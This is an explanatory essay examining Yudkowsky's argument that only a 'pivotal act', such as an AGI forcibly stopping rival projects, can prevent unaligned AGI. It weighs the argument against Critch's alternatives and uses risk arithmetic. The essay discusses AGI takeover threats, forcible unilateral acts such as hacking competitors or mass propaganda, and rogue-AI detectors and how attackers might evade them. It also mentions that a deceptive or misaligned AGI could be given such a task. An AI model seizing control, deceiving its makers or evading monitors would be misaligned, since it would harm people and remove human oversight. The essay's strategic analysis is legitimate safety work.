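# Is a Pivotal Act the Only Alternative to Unaligned AGI? The Argument and Its Proposed Exceptions

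## The argument that only a pivotal act prevents disaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition.

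Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour safe for humanity. An unaligned AGI is one whose makers have not managed this. Even if one company builds an aligned AGI, others will build their own, some with less care, and the first company's success does not protect anyone if one of these is unaligned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the only solution to this problem is for somebody to use an early AGI to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. He calls such a step a pivotal act. If nobody performs one, he expects a later developer to build an AGI that kills everyone.

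### How the argument runs

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the argument in June 2022, in items 4 to 7 of a long numbered list of "lethalities". In the earlier items, he argues that an AI far beyond human ability could acquire the means to kill everybody, and that if the first system able to do so is unaligned, its developers get no second try. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

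In item 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity faces a deadline because it cannot simply decide not to build AGI. The necessary chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He claims that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. After that, weaker and weaker actors will gain it, using ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software. He does not return to this exception in items 5 to 7, although the conclusion depends on ruling it out.

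Measurements of recent models support part of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private and four to six months on public ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and never by more than fourteen. All these gaps are well under Yudkowsky's two years. But they only show how soon runners-up catch up. Item 4 also requires the runners-up to become steadily smaller and poorer, since otherwise a pact among a few large developers might hold. Applying gaps between recent models to a system that could destroy the world is also an extrapolation.

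In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot stay safe by building something weak. A sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of such a rival was Facebook AI Research, whose leadership he considered dismissive of AGI safety.

In item 6 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act, a single very large task that prevents others from building an unaligned AGI. He had said much the same in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that MIRI published as Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021). There he guessed that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI, and somebody would have to act during it. He did not derive these figures, and those in the 2022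 list are slightly different, at six months to three years.

In item 7, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous that would stop every other AGI project and that people cannot already do without the AI. He thinks these requirements conflict. People cannot stop the other projects today because their owners do not want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. Stopping them would therefore require a system that finds solutions people could not have found, and such a system would not be safe merely because it is weak. Using GPT-4 to spread well-informed arguments on Twitter, for instance, would be "cool" but would not stop the rival laboratory. Yudkowsky also infers that no pivotal weak act exists from the fact that nobody has named one, which is a separate argument with its own problems. He seems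 to have become more confident over time. He had told Ngo that no act within human power existed "so far as I can tell", but in 2022 he wrote that there are no pivotal weak acts.

Ngo had proposed a gentler candidate, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. He thought a system trained to solve intellectual problems might be less dangerous than one trained to achieve results in the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI that solves alignment would be more dangerous than one that engineers tiny machines, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement. If Ngo is right, the first AGI could do something far less drastic than shutting down its competitors.

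### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". An AGI would design self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the air and melt the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train and run AI. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to handle the complications of the open world and melt nothing except GPUs, which makes the task needlessly hard to align.

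He means burning the GPUs as a measure of power. In the 2022 list he calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what somebody would have to do. He adds that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that works and therefore the right answer, and he could not disown it. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many proposals fail because either the system they describe could not do anything so powerful, or a system that could would not be easy to align.

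Yudkowsky also has a political reason for using the example. He believes that every sufficient act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics will entertain. A stand-in lets him discuss how much power such an act requires without having to defend a plan. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, easier to align and equally unacceptable, but did not say what it was. Critics can therefore examine the example he disowns, but they cannot check whether the other act would be as strong, or as hard to align, as he believes.

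### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" is older than the 2022 argument, and its definition is much wider. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, traces it to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a reference website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. Raemon first heard people discuss it in 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI published its 2021 conversations. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition does not require an AI, the use of force or a single actor.

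The billion-year criterion is meant to keep people from stretching the term "pivotal act". People can argue that almost any respectable project is relevant to the fate of the world. For example, a study of unemployed truck drivers bears on economic growth, which bears on relations between countries, which bear on an arms race in AI. Such a project is one small influence among many, whereas a pivotal act changes the situation by itself.

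Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate which events are pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. Someone deals cards until an ace, or another card that ends the dealing, turns up. A joker that permanently keeps all aces from appearing would have an enormous effect, though not necessarily a good one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. One that slows the dealing by 1% is also not pivotal.

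The 90% card stands for a case in which a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of working time per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be competing with the rest of the world on equal terms. This counts as pivotal even though nobody has shut down a competitor. Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now also counts. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, do not. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

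The AISafety.info entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the typical meaning as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, to reduce the risk that AI will destroy humanity, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. According to the entry, Yudkowsky always intended the act to involve powerful AI, which is hard to reconcile with Arbital's inclusion of human enhancement. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch, a critic of the strategy, has in mind acts of the form "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Johannes C. Mayer, 2023) complains that many people hear the phrase and think of somebody using AGI to take over the world.

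Raemon objects to a different shift in usage, in which people apply "pivotal" to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on the post replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan makes use of it. For example, if that plan works as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough.

Another commenter wanted to drop the term because it divides a continuum of actions into two kinds and encourages people to look for heroic deeds. This commenter argued that most AI safety should come from many interventions and layers of defence, as it does in a nuclear power plant. A defender of the term answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that a rule of thumb about complex systems can fail without warning in an exceptional case. The main disagreement is over whether small improvements add up. In terms of the card deck, forty cards that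 each add one percentage point would raise the odds from 50% to 90%, and none of them would be pivotal. Nobody in the exchange showed that forty such improvements exist, or that there is time to make them.

### The longer list on Arbital

Another entry, Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, places AI alignment inside a larger problem: how intelligent life from Earth can achieve most of its potential value. It has two stable end states, extinction and superintelligence, and the second can go well or badly depending on what the superintelligence wants. The entry lists three events that "could potentially" lead to the good version:

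- Somebody creates a fully aligned autonomous AGI, which Arbital's *AI alignment* describes as an AI "intended to neither require nor accept further direction".
- Somebody creates a limited AGI that is powerful enough to avert the creation of unaligned ones.
- People with enhanced intelligence, or a group of people linked through brain-computer interfaces, solve the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky's 2022 argument calls for a limited AGI, which carries out human orders of bounded scope and then stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than an autonomous one. It can ask its users what they meant, it needs only as much power as the task requires, and its makers have to describe one task to it rather than the whole of human values. The gain may be modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and the users face a lasting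 temptation to misuse the system. Keeping the system limited is not simple either. Yudkowsky notes in *Limited AGI* (2017) that an AGI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes that its makers could set to different levels of ability.

Arbital sets two conditions for accepting an alternative to aligned AI as the best one available. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would still be pivotal, and its success must open a clear path to victory. An AI that only reports whether a given mathematical statement has a formal proof might meet the first condition, but it fails the second because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. These conditions help choose between plans, but they cannot show that a list of plans is complete, because a strategy that is harder than alignment fails them and may still be possible.

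Enhanced humans might solve alignment without anyone having shut down the other AGI projects, an outcome that is neither a pivotal act in the narrow sense nor a fatal AGI. But they would have to finish before a careless developer built a fatal AGI, and the entry does not explain what would hold that developer back in the meantime.

In its strategy update, MIRI (2017) also gave time as its reason for concentrating on AGI. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, and reaching it would require some new technology to end the "acute risk period". MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. That forecast could be wrong, but if it is right, enhancement would come too late. The AGI's developer might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration, so even MIRI's preferred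 route did not require a lone company to act against the rest of the world. In a footnote, MIRI added that other paths to a good outcome were less probable, but still probable enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

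## What the argument has to assume to leave no third option

MIRI's footnote left room for other paths to a good outcome. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument leaves none, so it needs a stronger premise. Step by step, it runs:

1. Either somebody performs a pivotal act, or somebody eventually builds an unaligned AGI that kills everyone.
2. Humanity must not let an unaligned AGI kill everyone.
3. Therefore, somebody must perform a pivotal act.

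This pattern is called a disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not B; therefore A. It is valid, which means that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* (Tomić, 2021) gives a medical example: a physician should prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain; the symptoms will not remain; so the physician should prescribe pills. The argument is valid, but its first premise leaves out exercise or coaching to reduce stress, which might also relieve the symptoms.

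The AGI argument depends on the claim that if nobody performs a pivotal act, somebody will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone. The argument can seem safe from the objection above because it resembles the statement "either somebody performs a pivotal act or nobody does", which is true by logic alone, whatever "pivotal act" means. That statement doesn't mention a disaster, so Yudkowsky needs the further claim to get from it to his first premise.

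The claim covers every future in which nobody performs a pivotal act, including those with treaties, strict laws, better defences, or combinations that nobody has thought of yet. These futures have nothing else in common, and Yudkowsky has to show that they all end in ruin. Items 4 to 7 of his list give reasons to expect this of several kinds of strategy, such as building only weak systems or having the largest developers hold back together, but they do not show that these are the only kinds.

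The first premise could be read as a forecast or as a claim about what is possible. Suppose a treaty would work, but governments never sign it and an unaligned AGI kills everyone. The forecast would have come true even though there was another way out. Yudkowsky needs the claim about what is possible to conclude that somebody must perform a pivotal act, and a workable alternative refutes that claim even if nobody adopts it.

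### Two meanings of "pivotal act"

The first premise is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what counts as a pivotal act. In the widest sense, a pivotal act is anything that ends the danger. The premise is then nearly a tautology, because either something ends the danger or the danger continues and probably leads to disaster eventually. No counterexample is possible, since even a treaty that worked would count as a pivotal act. The premise therefore gives a government no reason to prefer building an AGI to negotiating a treaty.

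In the narrow sense, a pivotal act is one actor using AGI to stop everyone else by force. Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, counts an act as forcible if it violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to. He lists four kinds:

- hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data
- sending out tiny robots to destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone
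- generating mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means
- demonstrating a powerful threat and telling competitors to shut down "or else"

Force in this sense need not be violent, and the media campaign might not even be illegal. But the claim is now specific enough that a single workable strategy without such force would refute it.

Someone can easily defend the premise in the wide sense, which hardly anyone would dispute, and then draw the conclusion in the narrow sense, that the leading laboratory should prepare to destroy its rivals' computers. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon suspects that most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition, so they may not notice the change. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) separates the result from the way of reaching it, since humanity may need a large change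 of course without needing any one institution to bring it about.

Some strategies could be pivotal in Arbital's sense without being pivotal acts in the narrow sense. If several governments jointly sent troops to close illegal data centres, they would be using force, but with many actors and no AGI. In Arbital's example, a single company would use its AGI to run fifty simulated researchers at high speed, which requires no force. Anyone who claims that only a pivotal act can save humanity should therefore say which of these strategies the claim excludes.

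### What makes a dilemma false

In *Two is a Small Number*, Govier (2007) argues that a false dichotomy is nearly always a flaw in a premise rather than in the inference. She thinks people call it a fallacy because the argument flows so easily that they do not stop to examine its first premise. Often they have mistaken contraries for contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "somebody performs a pivotal act" and "nobody performs a pivotal act". Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. For example, nobody is both fat and thin, but many people are neither.

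Govier lists six ways a dichotomy can be false, and at least three are relevant to the choice between a pivotal act and an unaligned AGI. There may be options between the two. Both may come true, if somebody performs a pivotal act and an unaligned AGI kills everyone anyway. The terms may also be too unclear to classify cases, which is a fair criticism of "pivotal act".

A commenter on Critch's April post expected any realistic strategy to need both technical and political skill, with more of one making up for less of the other. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political skill, and a leader with unlimited political power would need no technical skill, but the commenter thought neither extreme plausible. Critch welcomed this as a correction to a debate that had presented the decision as either-or.

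Logicians disagree about what goes wrong when an argument leaves out an option. Tomić says the "or" premise is false because it is incomplete. Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, reply that an "or" statement is false only if each of its parts is false, and that finding an unmentioned alternative does not show this. Their example is an argument that Sweden and Finland must either remain vulnerable to Russia or join NATO. They add a third possibility, a mutual defence pact between the two countries. It then no longer follows that a country unwilling to remain vulnerable must join NATO, so they think the fault lies in the inference. They do not claim that the longer list is exhaustive, because they are not security experts and may have missed something.

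This dispute matters because naming an alternative does not refute the AGI argument. Yudkowsky knows that governments could sign a treaty, and he already counts that among the futures that end badly. A patient can answer a physician's argument for pills by mentioning exercise, if exercise is known to work, but a critic of Yudkowsky has to show that the treaty could work, which is much harder.

Unlike the AGI argument, a dilemma in the strict sense starts from two options and shows that each leads to a bad result. In one of Tomić's examples, an employee can confront an unfair boss or avoid the subject, and the boss will go on treating a colleague unfairly either way. The employee has overlooked a third option, which is going to the human resources department. Yudkowsky's position comes close to a strict dilemma, because he also argues that nobody is on course to align an AGI powerful enough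 for a pivotal act. If he is right, humanity needs a third option even more, but his argument implies that people should stop looking for one and that they are probably doomed.

### Critch's three steps

Critch had heard a version of the argument from dozens of people by April 2022. Some were joking, but he had met at least a dozen who were not. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he reconstructs it as follows:

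1. AGI is a dangerous technology that could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably develop an unsafe AGI eventually and cause human extinction.
3. Therefore, if the first group believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, it should use the AGI to build weapons that destroy other groups' hardware.

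Critch accepts the first step, and he would accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows". With this change, the premises show only that somebody in the world has to stop the unsafe projects, not that the first group has to do it or has to use AGI.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build these tools. He would rather have companies show outsiders what their systems can do before AGI arrives, so that others can help regulate it.

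A supporter of the argument can close the gap by adding the premise that nobody except the first group will act in time. One commenter on the post thought that most supporters already believe this, and that they are not committing a fallacy but are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions. This seems a fair reply to the charge of bad logic. But supporters then have to prove a forecast about governments, companies and voters, and evidence that AGI is dangerous cannot establish it.

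Another commenter questioned the second step, which Critch had accepted. The step is that another project will build an unsafe AGI and that this AGI will succeed in killing everyone. A safe AGI might protect people, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses or by shutting down any AI that attacked. A safe AGI with a lead might also extend that lead through ordinary commercial success. The commenter conceded that attack is often easier than defence, and that being careful might let less careful projects overtake the safe one. So the second step depends on how attack and defence compare and on how many groups build AGI.

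A later post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt the kind of pivotal act the argument recommends, even if it is risky, before AGIs that can improve themselves spread to others. The original two options can also leave out bad outcomes as well as good ones. The post describes one in which AGIs reliably obey orders and vicious people order theirs to attack first, which could lead to extinction or a permanent dystopia even with no unaligned AGI.

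### What "eventually" means in numbers

Yudkowsky and Critch's reconstruction both assume that another project will eventually cause the catastrophe. The strength of this assumption depends on the yearly risk, which is the probability that some developer causes the catastrophe in a given year if it has not already happened. If the yearly risk is always *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an illustrative yearly risk of 10%, the chance of surviving 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the chance of surviving a century is about 1 in 38,000. With a smaller constant risk, the chance of survival falls more slowly but still approaches zero.

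People made the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called a nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". Later in the Cold War, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone playing with 600 chambers instead of six can expect to live a hundred times as long, but anyone who keeps playing will be shot. Hellman thought that even abolishing nuclear weapons would not be enough, since people would still know how to build them. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about AGI, but Hellman's remedy was for countries to give up the way of thinking that leads to war, which one actor could not force on the others. The premise that disaster comes eventually does not favour one remedy over another.

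The disaster also doesn't have to come eventually if the risk keeps falling. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) found that if people reduce the yearly risk by a constant proportion, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting level. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves each year, it never reaches zero, but the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%.

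A quick check on such figures is that the total probability of catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the yearly risks, which here is 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, or 20%. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar sum for nuclear war by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the last, the total for all time is about 5%.

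However, Avenhaus and colleagues found that even if the risk keeps falling, war becomes certain in the long run when the reductions shrink at a constant rate. Suppose a safety effort cuts a 10% yearly risk by half in the first year, by a quarter in the second, by an eighth in the third, and so on. The risk falls to 5%, then 3.75%, then about 3.3%, but never below about 2.9%. This could easily happen to a real policy if governments took the easy measures first and then lost interest. The table compares this case with others.

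| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years | 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 5% every year | 36% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% every year | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| 10% at first, with reductions that fade | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% at first, halving each year | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Over 20 years, a constant annual risk of 1% is about as good as an annual risk that starts at 10% and halves every year. Over a century, the constant risk is far worse. Avenhaus and colleagues also found in their own calculations that the rate of reduction matters more than the starting level.

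The risk in one year also affects the risk in later years. The Strategist points out that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A frightening accident with AI might similarly make later years safer. But Yudkowsky expects the risk to rise, because cheaper computing lets more actors build AGI. If the yearly risk started at only 1% and rose by one percentage point a year, the chance of surviving 20 years would be about 10%, slightly lower than with a constant yearly risk of 10%. If the risk is rising, a third option would have to stop the rise before it could bring the risk down.

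Compounding a best guess of the yearly risk exaggerates the long-run danger if the same doubt about that risk applies to every year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Yudkowsky is right and the yearly risk is a constant 10%, and a 50% chance that he is wrong and there is no risk. The risk in the first year is 5%, but the chance of surviving forever is 50%. With a constant yearly risk of 5%, that chance would be zero.

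A third option therefore has to make the risk fall fast enough and keep falling, or hold it down until something permanent replaces it. It does not have to remove all risk at once. A treaty that held the yearly risk at 1% for 30 years would leave a 74% chance of reaching the end of that period. Whether this was enough would depend on what people had achieved by then, for example in alignment research.

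### When a pivotal act buys too little time

The same calculation applies to pivotal acts. Suppose somebody destroys every GPU in the world, and the yearly risk falls to zero for five years, then returns to 10% once manufacturers have replaced the hardware. The chance of surviving 25 years is then 12%, the same as the chance of surviving 20 years without the act. The actor would have gained five years and probably made enemies of most governments. To do better, the actor would have to keep others from rebuilding, or use the five years to solve the problem in another way.

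Even if the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument is correct, it shows only that humanity cannot survive without a pivotal act, not that it would survive with one. Under that premise, humanity faces either a pivotal act or a disaster, but both could happen. Inferring from "A or B" and "A" that B is false is a mistake that Tomić calls affirming a disjunct.

Attempting a pivotal act is also dangerous. Critch warns in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that an AGI given such a task might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers do not understand. Suppose that a pivotal act has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe and otherwise ends the danger for good. If the yearly risk without the act is 10%, the cumulative risk of waiting passes 50% after about seven years. If the yearly risk is 1%, this takes about 69 years, which leaves much more time to find something better. People who agree about how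 dangerous a pivotal act would be can therefore disagree about whether to attempt one if their estimates of the yearly risk differ.

### Three tests for a third option

A proposal has to pass three tests to refute the claim that only a pivotal act, in the narrow sense, can prevent disaster:

- **Does it avoid having one actor force the outcome with AGI?** Some proposals sound cooperative but depend on a leading company or country imposing the result if the others refuse. These are pivotal acts with an extra step.
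- **Does it bring the yearly risk down far enough, for long enough?** A proposal that only delays the catastrophe needs a second plan that can use the delay. The proposal also has to cover developers who do not want to take part, since one of them could be enough.
- **Could people carry it out?** A worldwide ban on computers might pass the other two tests, but nobody has a realistic way to impose one. The people involved need the means and a reason to act, and they have to act before somebody builds an unaligned AGI.

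The last test is the hardest to apply fairly, because few proposals on this scale can show in advance that they would succeed, and a critic can dismiss almost any of them as politically impossible. Any pivotal act, including the one that Yudkowsky has not named, should have to meet the same standard.

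## Spreading the work across many institutions

Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, and that any AI able to force one on the world would be too powerful to be safe by default. For this reason, he argues in two posts from April and June 2022 that many institutions should each do part of the work, rather than a single actor doing all of it. He calls this a pivotal process.

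The process would start before AGI arrives. Critch wants AI companies to demonstrate AI capabilities to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed that such capabilities were possible or worrying. These outsiders could then help regulate AI, with advice and equipment from the companies.

Several readers of the April post doubted that evidence would have this effect. One asked who the neutral outsiders were, since many of the clever people who knew about AI had already seen the danger and the rest would often be little help. Another expected impressive AI to create far more economic pressure to build AI than political pressure to regulate it. A third thought that self-driving cars or a solution to protein folding would not make governments listen. This reader thought a company would have to show that it could transform the world, which might start an arms race. The same demonstration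 could frighten one government and persuade another to begin its own project.

Critch writes that there are many viable ways to regulate AI without leaving everything to one company. He does not describe any in detail, and another reader asked for three examples.

### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives a simplified example of what a pivotal process might produce, which he calls an "AI immune system". In this example, the whole internet, including satellites and everyday connected devices, becomes much more secure, and electromagnetic pulse emitters around the world shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

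Imposing this system on everyone would be a pivotal act if one institution did it. If several states and companies separately designed the emitters, built them and installed them in different countries, the result would be the same, but it would come from a pivotal process. Critch thinks the process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time, and easier because no institution would keep alarming the others by planning to change the whole world on its own.

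Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the immune system proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and argued that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening plan until Critch made it more specific.

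Critch asked readers to assume that the system would work, because he only wanted to show that many actors could share a task. His example shows that, but it isn't evidence that a third option exists. And if the system needs worldwide surveillance and attacks on countries that refuse it, it may be as far outside mainstream politics as the acts it would replace.

Commenters discussed the technical difficulties in a long exchange below the post. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, replied that such attacks rarely matter in practice. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, get the target to run the attacker's code for minutes or days, and avoid crashing it. Engineers can already build simple computers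 that are practically impossible to hack remotely, because they run only fixed code and accept only authenticated messages.

A system that looks for rogue AI cannot ignore unfamiliar messages, however, because it has to inspect traffic that an attacker may have written. The commenter sketched a way to limit the damage:

- Many computers inspect the traffic, so that an attacker cannot easily overwhelm them all.
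- Each can send only alerts in a fixed format, through a separate device, to a central supervisor with no connection to the internet.
- Each also sends the supervisor a signal about 100 times a second, so that a crash does not go unnoticed.
- People review every alert before anyone acts on it.

An attacker might still take over one of the inspecting computers and send a false alert. The system could also fail without anyone hacking it, because nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI from its traffic. Another commenter said that an imprecise detector would shut down everything if it reacted quickly and let a rogue AI through if it reacted slowly. The commenter added that a precise detector, if never updated, would have to keep working on new kinds of AI that its makers had never tested it on, and that if it were updated, attackers could target the people and software that supply the updates.

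Even a very low error rate would cause trouble at this scale. A network that watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year would raise 1,000 false alarms a year. The security commenter thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a missile with an unusual warhead, so a system based in the United States might have to fire on China or Russia because of an alert that could be false. The countries involved would have to agree beforehand on who decides whether to fire, and that decision is the hardest part of the proposal to divide among many institutions.

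### What it costs to plan a pivotal act

Critch wants humanity to have emergency tools for destroying hardware, because they do less collateral harm than explosives or mass brainwashing, but he does not want AGI companies to plan them. One reason he gives in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm even if the company never gets the chance.

Such a company would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects them to distrust other institutions, which would then not want to work with them. As the company grew, its staff would also come to distrust each other, because new employees with ordinary opinions would look disloyal. If the company built a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down.

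Competitors would hear of the plan when employees changed jobs, and would fear losing any say over the future. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects frightened companies to take more risks to reach AGI first. The company's chief executive would also have reason to worry that an employee willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and try to turn an AGI against the company.

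Critch gives no real example to support these predictions about how people behave. He could hardly have given one, because he believed that none of the successful laboratories, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, had adopted the strategy. Some readers thought that intending a pivotal act would matter less than Critch expected. One thought AI companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would make little difference. Another argued that a company with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do. The AGI would then talk the company out of a pivotal act if the act was a bad idea, or into one if it was necessary, whatever the company had intended before. But this argument assumes that the company has aligned its AGI, and the racing and fear that Critch describes would make that less likely.

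As a compromise, a third reader suggested that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who find themselves able to carry one out perhaps should. By then they would know that AGI had arrived, that competitors were probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to stop at least one company. This avoids the hiring problem but does less to reduce the fear, because competitors would know that any leading company might act if it got the chance.

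A company could also plan to persuade governments first and act alone only if they refused. One commenter warned that such a plan could easily turn into a plan to act alone, because the company would decide for itself when persuasion had failed.

### Whether acting alone is easier

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems with acting together. In comments on the April post, he argued that a supporter of joint action has to show either that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not reduce that chance much more than aiming for joint action would.

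Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the intentions that lead up to it. He argued that no company could build a project capable of such an act without causing fear and panic along the way. Wentworth answered that he had allowed for this and still thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude".

This is a very strong claim, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100. Even if a unilateral act were certain to succeed, joint action could have at most a 1% chance. If the unilateral act had a 10% chance, joint action would have at most 0.1%. Wentworth did not calculate these odds.

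But he was right that the comparison matters more than the list of problems. Suppose the yearly risk is 10%, and a company's plan for a pivotal act raises it to 12% for the five years before the company acts. The chance of surviving those years falls from 59% to 53%. If the act then has a 50% chance of ending the danger for good, humanity has a 26% chance overall. A pivotal process that also took five years, without raising the risk, would need about a 45% chance of success to do as well. If the plan doubled the yearly risk to 20%, the process would need only about 28%. The risk added by fear and racing can therefore determine which route is better if their odds of success are similar, but not if one is 100 times as likely to succeed.

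Another commenter questioned whether acting alone was easy. A company that melted GPUs would need an AGI able to defeat every army to stop hostile governments from rebuilding them, and it would then have to govern the world or control those who did. Aligning such a system might be no easier than aligning a fully autonomous one. A defender of unilateral acts suggested that an AGI might instead persuade people through propaganda, or make nanomachines that nobody could eradicate and that kept destroying new GPUs. The critic thought that people would find ways around the nanomachines, and that propaganda on this scale amounted to taking over the world.

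If the critic is right, a company acting alone still faces much of the political problem that Wentworth wanted to avoid, because it has to control what every country does with computers, and has to do so after attacking them. Another participant in the exchange accepted this and concluded that neither route would work.

### The gain-of-function comparison

Wentworth's evidence against joint action concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses, bacteria and other infectious agents in ways that can make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. They do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

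Wentworth pointed out that by 2022 governments had plenty of ideas for regulating this research and had seen frightening demonstrations of what it could do, yet the world had not banned it. He asked why demonstrations of AI should have more effect. He also thought pathogens were the easier case, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody has a giant economic incentive to make one. The hardest problems with AI are difficult to notice, and companies can earn a great deal from it.

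Yudkowsky called Critch's plan for humanity to develop emergency shutdown tools "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be far simpler. Critch admitted that as an outside observer he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he thought it unproductive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate.

The lack of a ban is weak evidence of what governments would do under pressure if few people were pushing hard for one. One commenter had heard of vague plans to seek a ban as practice for banning dangerous AI, but recalled that leading biosecurity experts had not made this a priority because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk. Another commenter suggested that governments might respond more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them than to a dangerous virus. Someone else replied that a virus can threaten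 governments too, since Covid-19 had put both the United States and China under great strain.

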